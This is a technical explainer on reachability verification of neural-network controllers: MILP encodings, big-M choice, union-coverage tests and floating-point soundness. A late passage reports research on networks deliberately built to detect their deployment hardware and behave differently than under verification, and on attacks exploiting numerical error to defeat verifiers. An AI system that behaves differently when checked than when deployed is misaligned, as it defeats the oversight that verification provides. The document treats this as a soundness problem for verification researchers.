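The scores are equal at $x = 1.5$. In one dimension the template has only the directions $+1$ and $-1$, so each enclosure is an interval. For halving from $X_0$, the largest value of $0.5x$ with $1.5 \le x \le 2$ is 1 and the smallest is 0.75. The other combinations work the same way:

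| Interval | Action | States that lead to it | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[1, 2]$ | halve | $[1.5, 2]$ | $[0.75, 1]$ |
| $[1, 2]$ | add 0.4 | $[1, 1.5]$ | $[1.4, 1.9]$ |
| $[0.75, 1]$ | halve | none | none |
| $[0.75, 1]$ | add 0.4 | $[0.75, 1]$ | $[1.15, 1.4]$ |
| $[1.4, 1.9]$ | halve | $[1.5, 1.9]$ | $[0.75, 0.95]$ |
| $[1.4, 1.9]$ | add 0.4 | $[1.4, 1.5]$ | $[1.8, 1.9]$ |

This gives

$$X_1 = [0.75, 1] \cup [1.4, 1.9], \qquad X_2 = [0.75, 0.95] \cup [1.15, 1.4] \cup [1.8, 1.9].$$

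$X_1$ fails the coverage test because it contains numbers below 1. $X_2$ passes, since $X_0 \cup X_1$ is the interval $[0.75, 2]$. No bad state lies in that interval, so the system is safe for unlimited time.

Sensor error would add one more variable to the computation. If the reading can be off by up to 0.05, the controller could halve any $x$ from 1.45 upwards and add 0.4 to any $x$ up to 1.55. Then $X_1$ grows to $[0.725, 1] \cup [1.4, 1.95]$, and the test still passes at $k = 2$.

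The proof depends on keeping the action and the state in the same problem. If the verifier applied both actions to all of $X_0$, it would get $[0.5, 1] \cup [1.4, 2.4]$, and the bad state 0.5 would cause a false alarm. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) make the same objection to methods that first bound the controller's output and then apply the extreme outputs at every state.

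Bacci and colleagues tested a less crude separation. They analysed the network on its own to find, for each action, the range of values of each observed quantity for which the network might choose that action. They then used these ranges as conditions on the plant. This failed for every agent. One weakness of separate ranges is that they can't express a comparison between two readings. Suppose a controller brakes when the distance $d$ is smaller than the speed $v$, and both lie between 0 and 10. Braking occurs at nearly every value of $d$ and nearly every value of $v$, so the ranges permit it at $d = 9$, $v = 1$, where the controller would accelerate.

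### Turning the network into linear constraints

If $o_j$ is the network's score for action $j$, the condition $\sigma(y) = a$ becomes

$$o_j \le o_a \quad \text{for every action } j.$$

When actions tie for the top score, the constraint permits all of them. The real controller takes only one, so the constraint may add successors but can't remove any. In the example, the controller adds 0.4 at exactly $x = 1.5$, but the computed $X_1$ also contains 0.75, the result of halving 1.5.

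The scores are linear functions of the last hidden layer, so only the ReLU neurons need special treatment. Let $q$ be the weighted sum that enters a neuron, including its bias, and let $z = \max(q, 0)$ be its output. The encoding adds a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$:

$$0 \le z - q \le M s, \qquad 0 \le z \le M(1 - s), \qquad s \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $s = 0$, the neuron is on and passes its input through, since the left-hand constraint forces $z = q$. The other constraint requires this value to be between 0 and $M$. If $s = 1$, the neuron is off, so $z = 0$ and the left-hand constraint reduces to $-M \le q \le 0$. The paper calls $s$ the activation status, even though 1 means off. Together the two values of $s$ reproduce the ReLU function exactly for all $q$ between $-M$ and $M$.

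The problem is now a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. The cruise control networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so each problem contains 128 such variables for the network alone, giving up to $2^{128}$ combinations of neurons being on and off. A solver avoids trying them all by temporarily allowing fractional values of $s$, which lets it rule out large groups of combinations that can't improve on the best solution so far.

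### How large must M be?

If $q$ is outside the range from $-M$ to $M$, neither value of $s$ satisfies the constraints, so the solver excludes any state that produces such a $q$.

In the hand-worked example, $M = 1$ is enough because the input to $h_1$ never leaves $[-0.25, 1]$. Suppose the engineer sets $M = 0.6$. The encoding now excludes every $x$ above 1.6, so the solver applies halving only on $[1.5, 1.6]$ and finds the successors $[0.75, 0.8]$. The coverage test again passes at $k = 2$, with the supposed invariant $[0.75, 0.8] \cup [1, 2]$. If the bad states were those between 0.85 and 0.95, the verifier would wrongly declare the system safe, because the initial state 1.8 has the bad state 0.9 as its successor.

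With $M = 0.4$, the constant neuron $h_2 = 0.5$ violates its constraints, so every problem is infeasible and $X_1$ is empty. The test then passes, because the empty set is contained in $X_0$. The verifier might not report an error, because an infeasible problem is also the normal result when the controller never takes a particular action.

Bacci and colleagues describe $M$ as a sufficiently large upper bound on the values a neuron can take. $M$ must also be at least as large as the magnitude of the input $q$ when $q$ is negative. For example, a neuron whose input ranges from −10 to 1 never outputs more than 1, but it needs $M = 10$. An excessively large $M$ can make the result imprecise, because solvers accept values of $s$ that are only nearly whole. With $M = 10^6$ and a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, a neuron's output may be too high by 10. The result is still sound because it includes all real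 behaviour, but it may be too imprecise to use.

If the template bounds everything that the controller observes, the verifier can calculate a safe $M$ before each maximisation by passing the ranges of the observations through the network layer by layer. This works for cruise control, where the network reads only the distance and ego's speed and the template bounds both. (Ego's speed is the lead car's speed minus the difference.)

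#### The case of the cart-pole

The cart-pole benchmark is harder. The controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and it observes the cart's position and speed as well as the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\theta'$. The template bounds only $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so from $X_1$ onwards the reach sets contain arbitrarily large positions and speeds. If the network uses either of these two readings, some neuron's input is unbounded and any finite $M$ excludes part of the set.

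Bacci and colleagues nevertheless write that $M$ bounds neither the system's states nor the time horizon. According to Bacci's thesis, a large enough $M$ can be derived from reachable boundaries or found empirically. The first method doesn't work here because the abstract sets are unbounded in these two variables.

The next $\theta$ and $\theta'$ depend only on their current values and the action, so the cart's position and speed affect them only through the network's choice of action. Leaving out distant positions therefore doesn't invalidate the claim if every combination of angle, angular velocity and action that occurs there also occurs at a nearer position.

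Some finite $M$ always achieves this. For a given action and pattern of neurons being on or off, the states in $P$ that produce both form a polyhedron. Every point in a polyhedron can be reached from a bounded part of it by moving in directions in which the polyhedron extends forever. Because $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are bounded, moving in these directions changes only the cart's position and speed. So for each state in the polyhedron, there is a state in the bounded part with the same angle, angular velocity and action. There are only finitely many patterns, so a single $M$ can cover all the bounded parts.

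We can't tell from this argument how large $M$ has to be. Suppose the hidden neurons are $\max(x, 0)$ and 1, where $x$ is the cart's position, and the scores are $0.01\max(x, 0)$ and 1. The controller changes its action at $x = 100$. With $M = 50$ or $M = 70$, the solver considers only positions between $-M$ and $M$, so it misses the change and gets the same answer both times. An engineer who raised $M$ until the results stopped changing could easily stop at 70, although $M = 100$ is enough to find the change and 70 is not.

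Neither the paper nor the thesis's account of the encoding shows that the $M$ used for the cart-pole networks was large enough. The seven cart-pole proofs that Bacci and colleagues report, four at one time step and three at another, depend on $M$ being large enough. It is not known whether these proofs hold, but a calculation for those networks could settle it.

### A table for non-linear dynamics

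An MILP also requires the equations of motion to be linear. The cruise control equations are linear, but the accelerations of the cart and pole involve sines, cosines and products. Bacci and colleagues keep the linear equations and replace the non-linear ones with a table.

The verifier encloses the variables in the non-linear equations in a box and divides the box into $\kappa$ cells. For each cell, interval arithmetic (calculation with ranges in place of single numbers) gives a range that contains every possible output. The table pairs each input cell $[\underline{\xi}_i, \overline{\xi}_i]$ with its output range $[\underline{\pi}_i, \overline{\pi}_i]$. To put the table into the MILP, the verifier adds a variable $\zeta_i \in \{0,1\}$ for each row:

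$$
\begin{aligned}
\textstyle\sum_i (1-\zeta_i)\,\underline{\xi}_i \;&\le\; x_N \;\le\; \textstyle\sum_i (1-\zeta_i)\,\overline{\xi}_i, \\
\textstyle\sum_i (1-\zeta_i)\,\underline{\pi}_i \;&\le\; x_N^+ - c_N \;\le\; \textstyle\sum_i (1-\zeta_i)\,\overline{\pi}_i, \\
\textstyle\sum_i \zeta_i \;&=\; \kappa - 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The subscript $N$ marks the parts of the non-linear equations. The last line makes exactly one $\zeta_i$ equal to 0, which selects the active row. All the other terms vanish, so the current values must lie in that row's cell and the next values in its output range, apart from the disturbance $c_N$.

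The table is sound because every real input-output pair fits some row, but it does not record how the output varies within a cell. For $x^+ = x^2$ on $[0, 1]$ with two equal cells, the rows are $[0, 0.5] \to [0, 0.25]$ and $[0.5, 1] \to [0.25, 1]$. The true maximum in the direction $x^+ - x$ is 0, but the table allows $x = 0.5$ together with $x^+ = 1$, so the solver finds 0.5. With $n$ equal cells, it finds $1/n$.

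More cells give tighter sets but slower optimisation. Bacci and colleagues keep splitting the cells until the output ranges are as narrow as the user requires. The table for the cart-pole has two input variables, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so halving the cell width in both quadruples the number of rows. Dividing each into 20 parts takes 400 extra integer variables, over three times the network's 128 neurons. The verifier also needs a bounded box to divide, so the template for this benchmark must bound $\theta$ and $\theta'$.

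### Bounding the maximum instead of computing it

A post operator may return a set larger than the true reach set, so it needs only an upper bound on the maximum in each direction. If an MILP solver runs out of time, the verifier must use the upper bound that the solver has proved, because the best solution found so far may be below the maximum. Many recent tools calculate upper bounds directly, without an MILP.

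The usual technique is *linear bound propagation*. Suppose the input $q$ of a ReLU neuron lies between $\ell$ and $u$. If both are positive or both negative, the neuron is linear on that range. If $\ell < 0 < u$, two straight lines enclose its output:

$$\alpha q \;\le\; \max(q, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(q - \ell)}{u - \ell}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The tool starts from the quantity to be bounded and works backwards through the network, replacing each neuron with whichever line gives a valid bound. This produces a linear function of the state that lies above the original quantity everywhere in a box of states. The signs of the function's coefficients determine which corner of the box gives its maximum. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

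The bound may be loose. For $h_1 = \max(x-1, 0)$ on the box $[0.5, 2]$, $x-1$ ranges from −0.5 to 1, and the upper line gives $1/3$ at $x = 1$, where the true output is 0. Cutting the box at $x = 1$ makes the neuron linear on each piece, so both bounds are exact. *Branch and bound* repeats such cuts wherever the bound is too loose. MILP solvers also branch, but they generally solve a linear program for each branch. Li and colleagues say that such methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, whereas bound propagation can treat tens of thousands of boxes at once on one processor.

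Sloping lines also help bound non-linear dynamics. On $[0, 1]$, the line through the endpoints of $x^2$ gives $x^+ \le x$. This single line gives the exact maximum of $x^+ - x$, which is 0, while the interval table only approaches it as the number of cells grows.

Other researchers were already using these ideas around the time of the 2021 paper. Everett and colleagues replaced the network with linear upper and lower bounds, so that each face of the next polyhedron could be computed with a linear program. They used some of the time this saved to divide the initial set, and report bounds ten times tighter than those of a competing method based on semidefinite programming, in half the time. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, solve the same maximisation for each template direction as Bacci and colleagues,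 but use branch and bound with propagated bounds. To use existing software, they rewrite the plant and the controller together as one ReLU network. ReLU layers can pass the plant's state through unchanged because $x = \max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0)$.

#### What the newer tools gain

Akinwande and colleagues compare their 2026 verifier, CLIPPER, with OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, two tools that encode the plant and network as MILPs. The test problems come from a 2025 competition for verifiers of neural network control systems. One is a cruise control problem in which the lead car brakes and the controller has five layers of 20 neurons. CLIPPER verified all 50 steps of this problem in 0.5 seconds, while the MILP tools took 12 and 111 seconds. In another problem, a controller with a single layer of 500 neurons steers a simple model of a car. CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while the MILP tools took 3,941 and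 16,348 seconds.

CLIPPER completed 10 of the 12 problems, and the MILP tools completed four each. Most of that difference arises because the MILP encodings require ReLU controllers, while several of the problems use smooth activation functions. The MILP tools could also handle the largest ReLU network in the comparison, but slowly. That network has 500 neurons, about four times as many as the cruise control agents of Bacci and colleagues. The comparison is therefore better evidence that CLIPPER is faster than that it can verify larger networks. Every tool, including CLIPPER, failed on a spacecraft docking problem with two layers of 256 neurons and on a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

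These controllers output numbers, such as a force, instead of choosing from a list of actions. When a controller does choose from a list and the best action is undecided within a box, the reach set must include the successors of every action that might score highest. In the hand-worked example, the box $[1.4, 1.9]$ contains the switching point 1.5. After four cuts at midpoints, the undecided piece is $[1.49375, 1.525]$. Halving the states in this piece gives values down to 0.747, whereas the exact calculation stopped at 0.75. The coverage test now narrowly fails at $k = 2$ and passes at $k = 3$. Li and colleagues describe a feature that could make the calculation more precise by letting their verifier prove conditions joined by "or". For a given action, an engineer could use it to prove that, for every state in a box, either another action scores higher, or the state is outside $P$, or its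 successor satisfies a proposed bound.

The box has to be finite. The cruise control strip has unbounded positions, but it would become finite if the engineer described the system by distance and speeds alone. The cart-pole's position can't be left out this way, because the network reads it. Bound propagation over an unlimited range of positions would normally return an infinite bound, which is a visible failure, unlike an $M$ that is too small.

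The tightest sets from these tools are often unsuitable for the coverage test. Entesari and Fazlyab compute each reach set directly from $X_0$, partly because boxes are easier to subdivide than general polyhedra. A set computed this way may miss some successors of the previous set, as in the earlier example of the counter. CLIPPER has the same limitation in one mode, where its bounds refer back to the initial state across several steps. In its default mode, CLIPPER computes each box from the previous one, which is a valid post operator. But boxes lose the relations between variables, which Akinwande and colleagues name as the tool's main limitation. A verifier could keep those relations by propagating a bound for each template direction, starting again from $X_t$ at every step.

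## How is containment in a union of sets checked?

The newest reach set is a union of polyhedra, so the verifier can run the coverage test on them one at a time. Let $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ be the polyhedra that make up all the earlier sets. The test passes if every polyhedron $P$ in the newest set lies inside $Q_1 \cup \dots \cup Q_m$.

### One polyhedron inside another

Checking whether a polyhedron $P$ lies inside a single earlier polyhedron $Q$ is easy. If $P$ and $Q$ share a template, the verifier stores each as a list of bounds, one per direction. $P$ lies inside $Q$ if no bound of $P$ exceeds the corresponding bound of $Q$. For the cruise control template, this takes eight comparisons.

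The comparison can miss a containment if the bounds of $P$ are looser than they need to be. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are both the square with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, but the list for $P$ also contains $x+y \le 5$ and the list for $Q$ contains $x+y \le 2$. The two sets are identical, yet the comparison fails because 5 is larger than 2. Bacci and colleagues compute each bound by maximisation, which gives the tightest possible value, so polyhedra that come straight from their post operator don't have this problem. A tool that may overestimate the maxima, or that cuts polyhedra into pieces, may first have to tighten the bounds with one linear program per direction.

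If the templates differ, the verifier takes each face $\langle a, x\rangle \le b$ of $Q$ and maximises $\langle a, x\rangle$ over $P$. $P$ lies inside $Q$ exactly when every maximum is at most $b$.

The verifier can check whether $P$ is contained in $Q$ in polynomial time because it describes $Q$ by its faces. The survey *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* cites a proof by Freund and Orlin that the problem is *coNP-complete* if $P$ is given by its faces and $Q$ by its corners. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) states that the other three combinations of faces and corners take only polynomial time.

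### A search for an uncovered point

Comparing $P$ with each part of a union separately can miss a containment. For example, the interval $[1,3]$ lies inside $[0,2] \cup [2,4]$ but in neither part. Testing only the corners of $P$ is enough for a single convex $Q$, but not for a union. Both ends of $[0,3]$ belong to $[0,1] \cup [2,3]$, but the point 1.5 does not.

An exact test looks for a point of $P$ that is outside every earlier polyhedron. Such a point must violate at least one face of each $Q_i$. Let $q_{ij}$ be the bound of $Q_i$ in direction $\delta_j$. The verifier chooses one face $j(i)$ of each $Q_i$ and solves the linear program

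$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & s \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x \in P, \\
& \langle \delta_{j(i)}, x\rangle - q_{i,j(i)} \ge s \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m.
\end{aligned}
$$

At the solution, $s$ is the smallest of the $m$ chosen violations. The verifier solves this problem for every choice of faces and keeps the largest $s$. If the largest $s$ is positive, the corresponding $x$ is outside every $Q_i$. Conversely, if some point of $P$ is outside every $Q_i$, it violates at least one face of each, and choosing those faces gives a positive $s$. The earlier polyhedra therefore cover $P$ exactly when the largest $s$ is at most zero.

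For $P = [1,3]$, each earlier interval has two faces, so there are four choices:

| Face of $[0,2]$ to violate | Face of $[2,4]$ to violate | Largest $s$ | Attained at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 2$ | $x \ge 2$ | 0 | $x = 2$ |
| $x \le 2$ | $x \le 4$ | −1 | $x = 3$ |
| $x \ge 0$ | $x \ge 2$ | −1 | $x = 1$ |
| $x \ge 0$ | $x \le 4$ | −2 | $x = 2$ |

The largest value is 0, so the two intervals cover $P$. If the second interval started at 2.1 instead of 2, the first row would give $s = 0.05$ at $x = 2.05$, in the middle of the gap.

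A solver can search through the choices itself if the verifier adds a variable $b_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$ for each face and requires

$$\langle \delta_j, x\rangle \ge q_{ij} + s - M(1 - b_{ij}), \qquad \textstyle\sum_j b_{ij} = 1 \text{ for each } i.$$

This is another MILP with a large constant $M$, and if $M$ is too small, the program can again report containment that does not hold. Take $P = [5,10]$, a single earlier interval $[0,1]$ and $M = 4$. If the solver chooses $x \le 1$ as the face to violate, then $s \le x - 1$, but the constraint for the unchosen face $x \ge 0$ also requires $s \le 4 - x$, which is at most −1 on $P$. If it chooses $x \ge 0$ instead, $s$ is at most −5. Both bounds are negative, so the program would wrongly report that $[0,1]$ covers $[5,10]$.

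A safe $M$ is easier to find here than for the neural network. The verifier only has to check whether $s$ can be positive, so it can cap $s$ at 1. $M$ is then large enough if it is at least $1 + q_{ij} - \langle \delta_j, x\rangle$ for every face and every $x$ in $P$, so 11 is enough in this example. In all three benchmarks of Bacci and colleagues, the template bounds each of its expressions from both sides, so $M$ can be calculated from the bounds of $P$. This works even for the cart-pole, because the cart's unbounded position doesn't appear in the template.

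### How much work can this take?

There are $f^m$ ways to choose one face from each of $m$ earlier polyhedra with $f$ faces each. For an average cruise control invariant of 610 polyhedra with eight directions each, this number has 551 digits.

A solver can skip most of these, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. The coverage problem is coNP-complete even if all the polyhedra are boxes, as a translation from logic shows. Consider a formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", all of which have to be true. This clause is false only when $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. Represent it by the box

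$$a \le \tfrac12, \qquad b \ge \tfrac12, \qquad c \le \tfrac12$$

inside the cube where every variable lies between 0 and 1. If some assignment of zeros and ones makes the whole formula true, the corresponding corner of the cube is outside every box. If no assignment does, then rounding any point of the cube to zeros and ones makes some clause false, and the point lies in that clause's box. So the boxes cover the cube exactly when the formula can't be satisfied, and a fast coverage test would also settle satisfiability quickly. In the other direction, a single uncovered point is a short proof that coverage fails, which puts the problem in coNP.

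Villanueva and Houska (2026), in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete*, found a similar difficulty with just one polytope. They ask whether every state in a polytope given by its faces has a permitted control input that keeps a linear system inside the polytope. Each state may need a different input, much as each point of $P$ may lie in a different $Q_i$. The states that have a suitable input form a convex set, so checking the polytope's corners is enough, but there may be exponentially many of them. In the coverage test, the union need not be convex, so checking the corners of $P$ is not enough even if there are only a few.

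These results concern the worst case as the number of dimensions grows, and the benchmarks have few dimensions. The cruise control template bounds four quantities, but two of them are fixed within each polyhedron after $X_0$. The lead car's speed is always 28 m/s, and each polyhedron comes from a single action, so ego's acceleration in it is exactly 1 or −1. For a given acceleration, only the distance and the difference in speed vary, and the polyhedra are rectangles in a plane. Extending the edges of 610 rectangles across $P$ cuts it into at most $1{,}221^2$ cells, about 1.5 million. Each cell is entirely inside or outside any given rectangle, so the verifier can decide coverage by testing one interior point per cell.

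For the cart-pole with the longer time step, the invariants had 125 octagons on average. Their 1,000 edges, extended to full lines, divide the plane into at most 500,501 pieces. In $n$ dimensions, the number of pieces grows roughly like the $n$th power of the number of faces, which is manageable in two dimensions but not in the twelve of a quadrotor.

### Subtracting the earlier sets

The other exact method subtracts the earlier polyhedra from $P$ one at a time and checks whether anything remains. To subtract $Q_1$, the verifier takes each of its faces in turn, cuts off the part of $P$ beyond that face, stores that part as a separate piece, and continues with the rest. What is left of $P$ after the last face lies inside $Q_1$, so the verifier discards it. The verifier then subtracts $Q_2$ from each stored piece, and so on. For example, subtracting $[0,2]$ from $[1,3]$ leaves the part above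 2, and subtracting $[2,4]$ from that leaves nothing.

Each subtraction can replace a piece with up to $f$ new ones. For example, removing the square $[1,2]^2$ from the middle of $[0,3]^2$ leaves four rectangles. The worst case is therefore exponential again, although subtracting an earlier polyhedron that doesn't overlap a piece leaves the piece unchanged. Comparing bounding boxes identifies many of these non-overlapping polyhedra with little computation. *Revisiting Polyhedral Analysis* proposes a heuristic called boxed polyhedra to speed up work with finite collections of polyhedra.

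If the test fails, the version of the procedure with a waiting list can add only the uncovered pieces of $P$ to the visited list and compute only their successors. The covered part belongs to visited polyhedra, so the verifier has already dealt with its successors. If all the polyhedra share a template, the pieces fit it too, since every cut is parallel to an existing face.

The Parma Polyhedra Library, software for this kind of analysis, has a routine that subtracts in this way. In the source code published by BUGSENG, the version for grids (regularly spaced sets of points) goes through the earlier sets and, for each one, drops the remaining pieces it contains. It returns true as soon as no pieces remain.

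### Comparing with one earlier polyhedron at a time

Before starting an exact test, a verifier can check whether $P$ lies inside any single $Q_i$. With 610 earlier polyhedra and eight directions, this takes at most 4,880 comparisons. If $P$ lies inside one of them, the union contains $P$, but the union may still contain $P$ even if no single $Q_i$ does.

Software libraries can make the two tests easy to confuse. In the mailing-list thread *Equality of 2 non-convex constraints?*, a user of the Parma library reported that `contains` returned false for two unions of polyhedra, even though subtracting either union from the other left nothing. A respondent explained that `contains` requires each polyhedron in one list to lie inside a single polyhedron of the other. To compare the unions themselves, the user needed `geometrically_covers`, which, according to BUGSENG's documentation, checks whether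 every point of one union is also in the other.

Cutting $P$ into smaller pieces lets the test for containment in a single earlier set succeed in more cases. If the verifier cuts $[1,3]$ at 2, each half lies inside a single earlier interval. But if the earlier intervals were $[0, 1.9]$ and $[1.9, 4]$, repeatedly cutting pieces at their midpoints would never finish, because one piece would always straddle 1.9. Cutting along the faces of the earlier polyhedra avoids this, and amounts to subtracting those polyhedra from $P$.

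#### Which test did the 2021 prototype use?

Bacci and colleagues don't explain how their program checks containment in the union. The wording in Bacci's thesis, "the set of previously visited abstract states", could mean either test.

A later chapter of the thesis, on controllers that pick actions at random, suggests that the 2021 program checked containment in single polyhedra rather than in their union. The chapter refers back to the use of containment for finding invariants and illustrates its own check by comparing successors with one visited polyhedron. If the 2021 program did the same, its proofs are still valid, but it may have missed some or found them later than necessary. The number of agents it proved safe would then be a lower limit on the number the union test could prove safe with the same reach sets and enough time.

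In the later chapter's bouncing-ball example, run for 20 steps with rectangles and the larger of two starting regions, the check cut the number of polyhedra from 18,890 to 1,727 and the running time from 91 minutes to 30. It also raised the bound on the probability of failure from 0.006 to 0.63, because the program treats a covered polyhedron as if it were the larger one that contains it. A proof of safety for unlimited time doesn't have this problem, because the larger polyhedron is already in the invariant and dropping the smaller one doesn't add any states.

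### Pruning the visited list

Deleting a visited polyhedron that the others cover leaves the union $U$ unchanged, so $U$ still contains the initial states, no step leads out of it, and its overlap with the bad set, if any, is the same. The deletion also speeds up later coverage tests, since the exponent in $f^m$ is the number of earlier polyhedra.

Database researchers have used the same idea. *Subsumption and indexing in constraint query languages with linear arithmetic constraints* (Srivastava, 1993) considers queries that a program answers by applying rules repeatedly to derive new facts. After each round, the program checks whether it has derived anything new and stops if it hasn't. It can also discard facts that others subsume, so later rounds don't use them.

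However, pruning can make the test against single polyhedra miss a containment. Suppose the visited list contains $[0,2]$, $[2,4]$ and $[1,3]$. The last interval is redundant because the first two cover it. If the program deletes it and later encounters $[1.5, 2.5]$, no remaining interval contains the new one, although $[1,3]$ would have. A program that compares only with single polyhedra should therefore delete a polyhedron only if a single other one contains it, because anything inside the deleted polyhedron is then also inside the remaining one.

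### What can a small numerical error do?

The calculations so far have been exact, but most optimisation software uses *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. It also accepts a constraint that is violated by less than some tolerance. In a coverage test, this tolerance can produce a false proof.

Suppose each step sends $x$ to $x + 0.0000001$ and the system starts in $X_0 = [0,1]$. Then

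$$X_1 = [0.0000001,\ 1.0000001],$$

which extends past $X_0$ by one ten-millionth. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the program reports coverage after one step. But the state $x = 1$ reaches 2 after ten million steps. If the bad set is $x \ge 2$, the program has declared an unsafe system safe. At ten steps per second, the failure would occur after about eleven and a half days.

Over 1,000 steps, the same system drifts by only 0.0001, so a proof for a bounded number of steps could easily allow for the error. Passing the coverage test is taken to mean that the system never leaves $U$, however many steps it takes, but repeated steps through a tiny gap can carry it any distance. Pruning with a tolerance can open similar gaps. If the list contains $[0,1]$, $[1.0000005, 2]$ and $[0.5, 1.5]$, a program with a tolerance of 0.000001 may delete the last interval as redundant and leave a gap between the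 other two.

The remedy is to arrange every approximation so that an error can only make the proof fail:

| Calculation | What to do in case of doubt |
|---|---|
| Bounds of a new polyhedron | Round them up, which makes the polyhedron larger |
| Choice of action | Keep every action that might have the highest score |
| Overlap with the bad set | Report an overlap |
| Coverage | Report that $P$ is not covered |

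The verifier must start from the upper limit that the solver has proved when it computes the bounds, even if the solver finishes normally. Solvers usually stop once their best solution is close enough to this limit, so the true maximum may lie between the two. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which reuses the 2021 post operator, solves its MILPs with Gurobi, a commercial floating-point solver. Bacci and colleagues don't describe any safeguards against rounding in the 2021 prototype. Their proofs may well hold under a more careful calculation, but the paper doesn't show this.

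Treating every doubtful case as uncovered can make a verifier reject a true containment. For $[1,3]$ and the intervals $[0,2]$ and $[2,4]$, the largest $s$ is exactly 0, but a solver might return 0.000000001. A verifier that requires a clearly negative $s$ would then count $[1,3]$ as uncovered. Polyhedra often touch, as these two intervals do at 2, because the verifier assigns states with tied scores to both actions.

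One solution is to enlarge each polyhedron slightly before storing it and compute its successors from the enlarged version. Neighbouring polyhedra then overlap instead of just touching. If the verifier enlarges the two earlier intervals by 0.000001 at each end, the largest $s$ for $[1,3]$ becomes −0.000001. Enlarging also prevents the false proof in the drift example, because the enlarged initial set ends at 1.000001, but its successor set ends at 1.0000011 and fails the test.

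If all the polyhedra share a template, the verifier can check containment in a single earlier polyhedron without a tolerance. Computers can compare two stored floating-point numbers exactly, so errors arise only when the verifier calculates the bounds, and it can round those up. The rectangles in cruise control don't need a tolerance either, even when the verifier checks whether a union covers them. For other shapes, the verifier can solve the linear programs with exact fractions, which is slower. When a solver finds an uncovered point, the verifier only needs to check that point with exact fractions.

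### Is the deployed network the one that was verified?

Even a verifier without rounding errors may analyse a slightly different network from the one in the car. The MILP describes a network that calculates with real numbers, but the car's computer uses floating point, where the result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

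*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantees. It tests image classifiers trained to be robust and constructs images that exploit the errors. It also presents an attack on CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, but this attack requires the attacker to modify the network's architecture or weights.

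Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, go further and claim that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of guarantees the safety of deployed networks. A verifier may correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic but fail to bound the deployed network's output. They demonstrated this with networks that detect features of the computer running them, such as the order and precision of its operations, and behave differently in deployment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

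The experiment shows that a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed program, especially if the network comes from an untrusted source. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces controllers with the same fault, because these networks were designed to deceive a verifier.

For a controller that chooses from a list of actions, rounding matters only if it changes which score is highest. If each score can be off by at most $\varepsilon$, the verifier can replace the condition for choosing action $a$ with

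$$o_j \le o_a + 2\varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } j.$$

In the hand-worked network that halves $x$ or adds 0.4, an error of up to $\varepsilon = 0.001$ makes either action possible for $x$ between 1.498 and 1.502. $X_1$ grows to $[0.749, 1] \cup [1.4, 1.902]$, and the coverage test still passes at $k = 2$.

It is hard to find an $\varepsilon$ that holds for every order and precision of operations the deployed computer might use. Szász and colleagues argue that this practical kind of soundness is significantly harder to compute. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* suggests modelling the floating-point details in both the verifier and the deployed program, or using *quantised* networks, which avoid floating point. If such a network calculates with whole numbers that stay within the computer's range, its sums are the same in any order.

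## Why can the procedure end without an answer, or never end?

Settling every doubtful case on the side of caution keeps the verifier from giving a false proof, but it doesn't ensure that the verifier finds a proof at all. A run can go in four ways:

| What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The coverage test passes and no set overlaps $B$ | The system is safe for unlimited time |
| $X_t$ overlaps $B$ | The system is safe up to step $t-1$, and the rest is open |
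| Time or memory runs out after $X_t$, with no overlap so far | The system is safe up to step $t$, and the rest is open |
| The run would continue forever | The same as when time runs out |

Nobody can directly observe that a run never ends, because someone has to stop the program eventually. Bacci and colleagues stopped runs after 300 seconds, which may have cut off some nearly complete proofs, since even their successful cruise control runs with exact sensors took nearly three minutes on average. Their results don't show how many of the unsuccessful runs ended in an overlap and how many ran out of time.

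### When is an overlap a false alarm?

When a reach set overlaps $B$, the sets alone don't show whether the system can actually reach a bad state or whether the overlap contains only states that the post operator added. A single step can cause such a false alarm, for instance if the successors fill two separate intervals and the enclosure also covers a bad state in the gap between them.

A false alarm can also build up over many steps. Let each step rotate the point $(x,y)$ by 45 degrees around the origin and shrink its distance from the origin to 80%:

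$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; \frac{0.8}{\sqrt 2}\,(x - y,\; x + y).$$

The system starts in the square $X_0 = [-1,1]^2$, and a state is bad if $|x| \ge 5$. Every initial state is within 1.42 of the origin, and every step brings the state closer, so the system is safe.

A verifier that uses rectangles replaces the rotated square, which stands on one corner, with the smallest rectangle around it. That rectangle is a square about 1.13 times as wide as the original. The next step rotates this larger square, including the corners that the system can't reach, and encloses the result again.

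| Step | Largest $\lvert x\rvert$ in the rectangle | Largest $\lvert x\rvert$ the system can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 4.98 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 5.63 | 0.04 |

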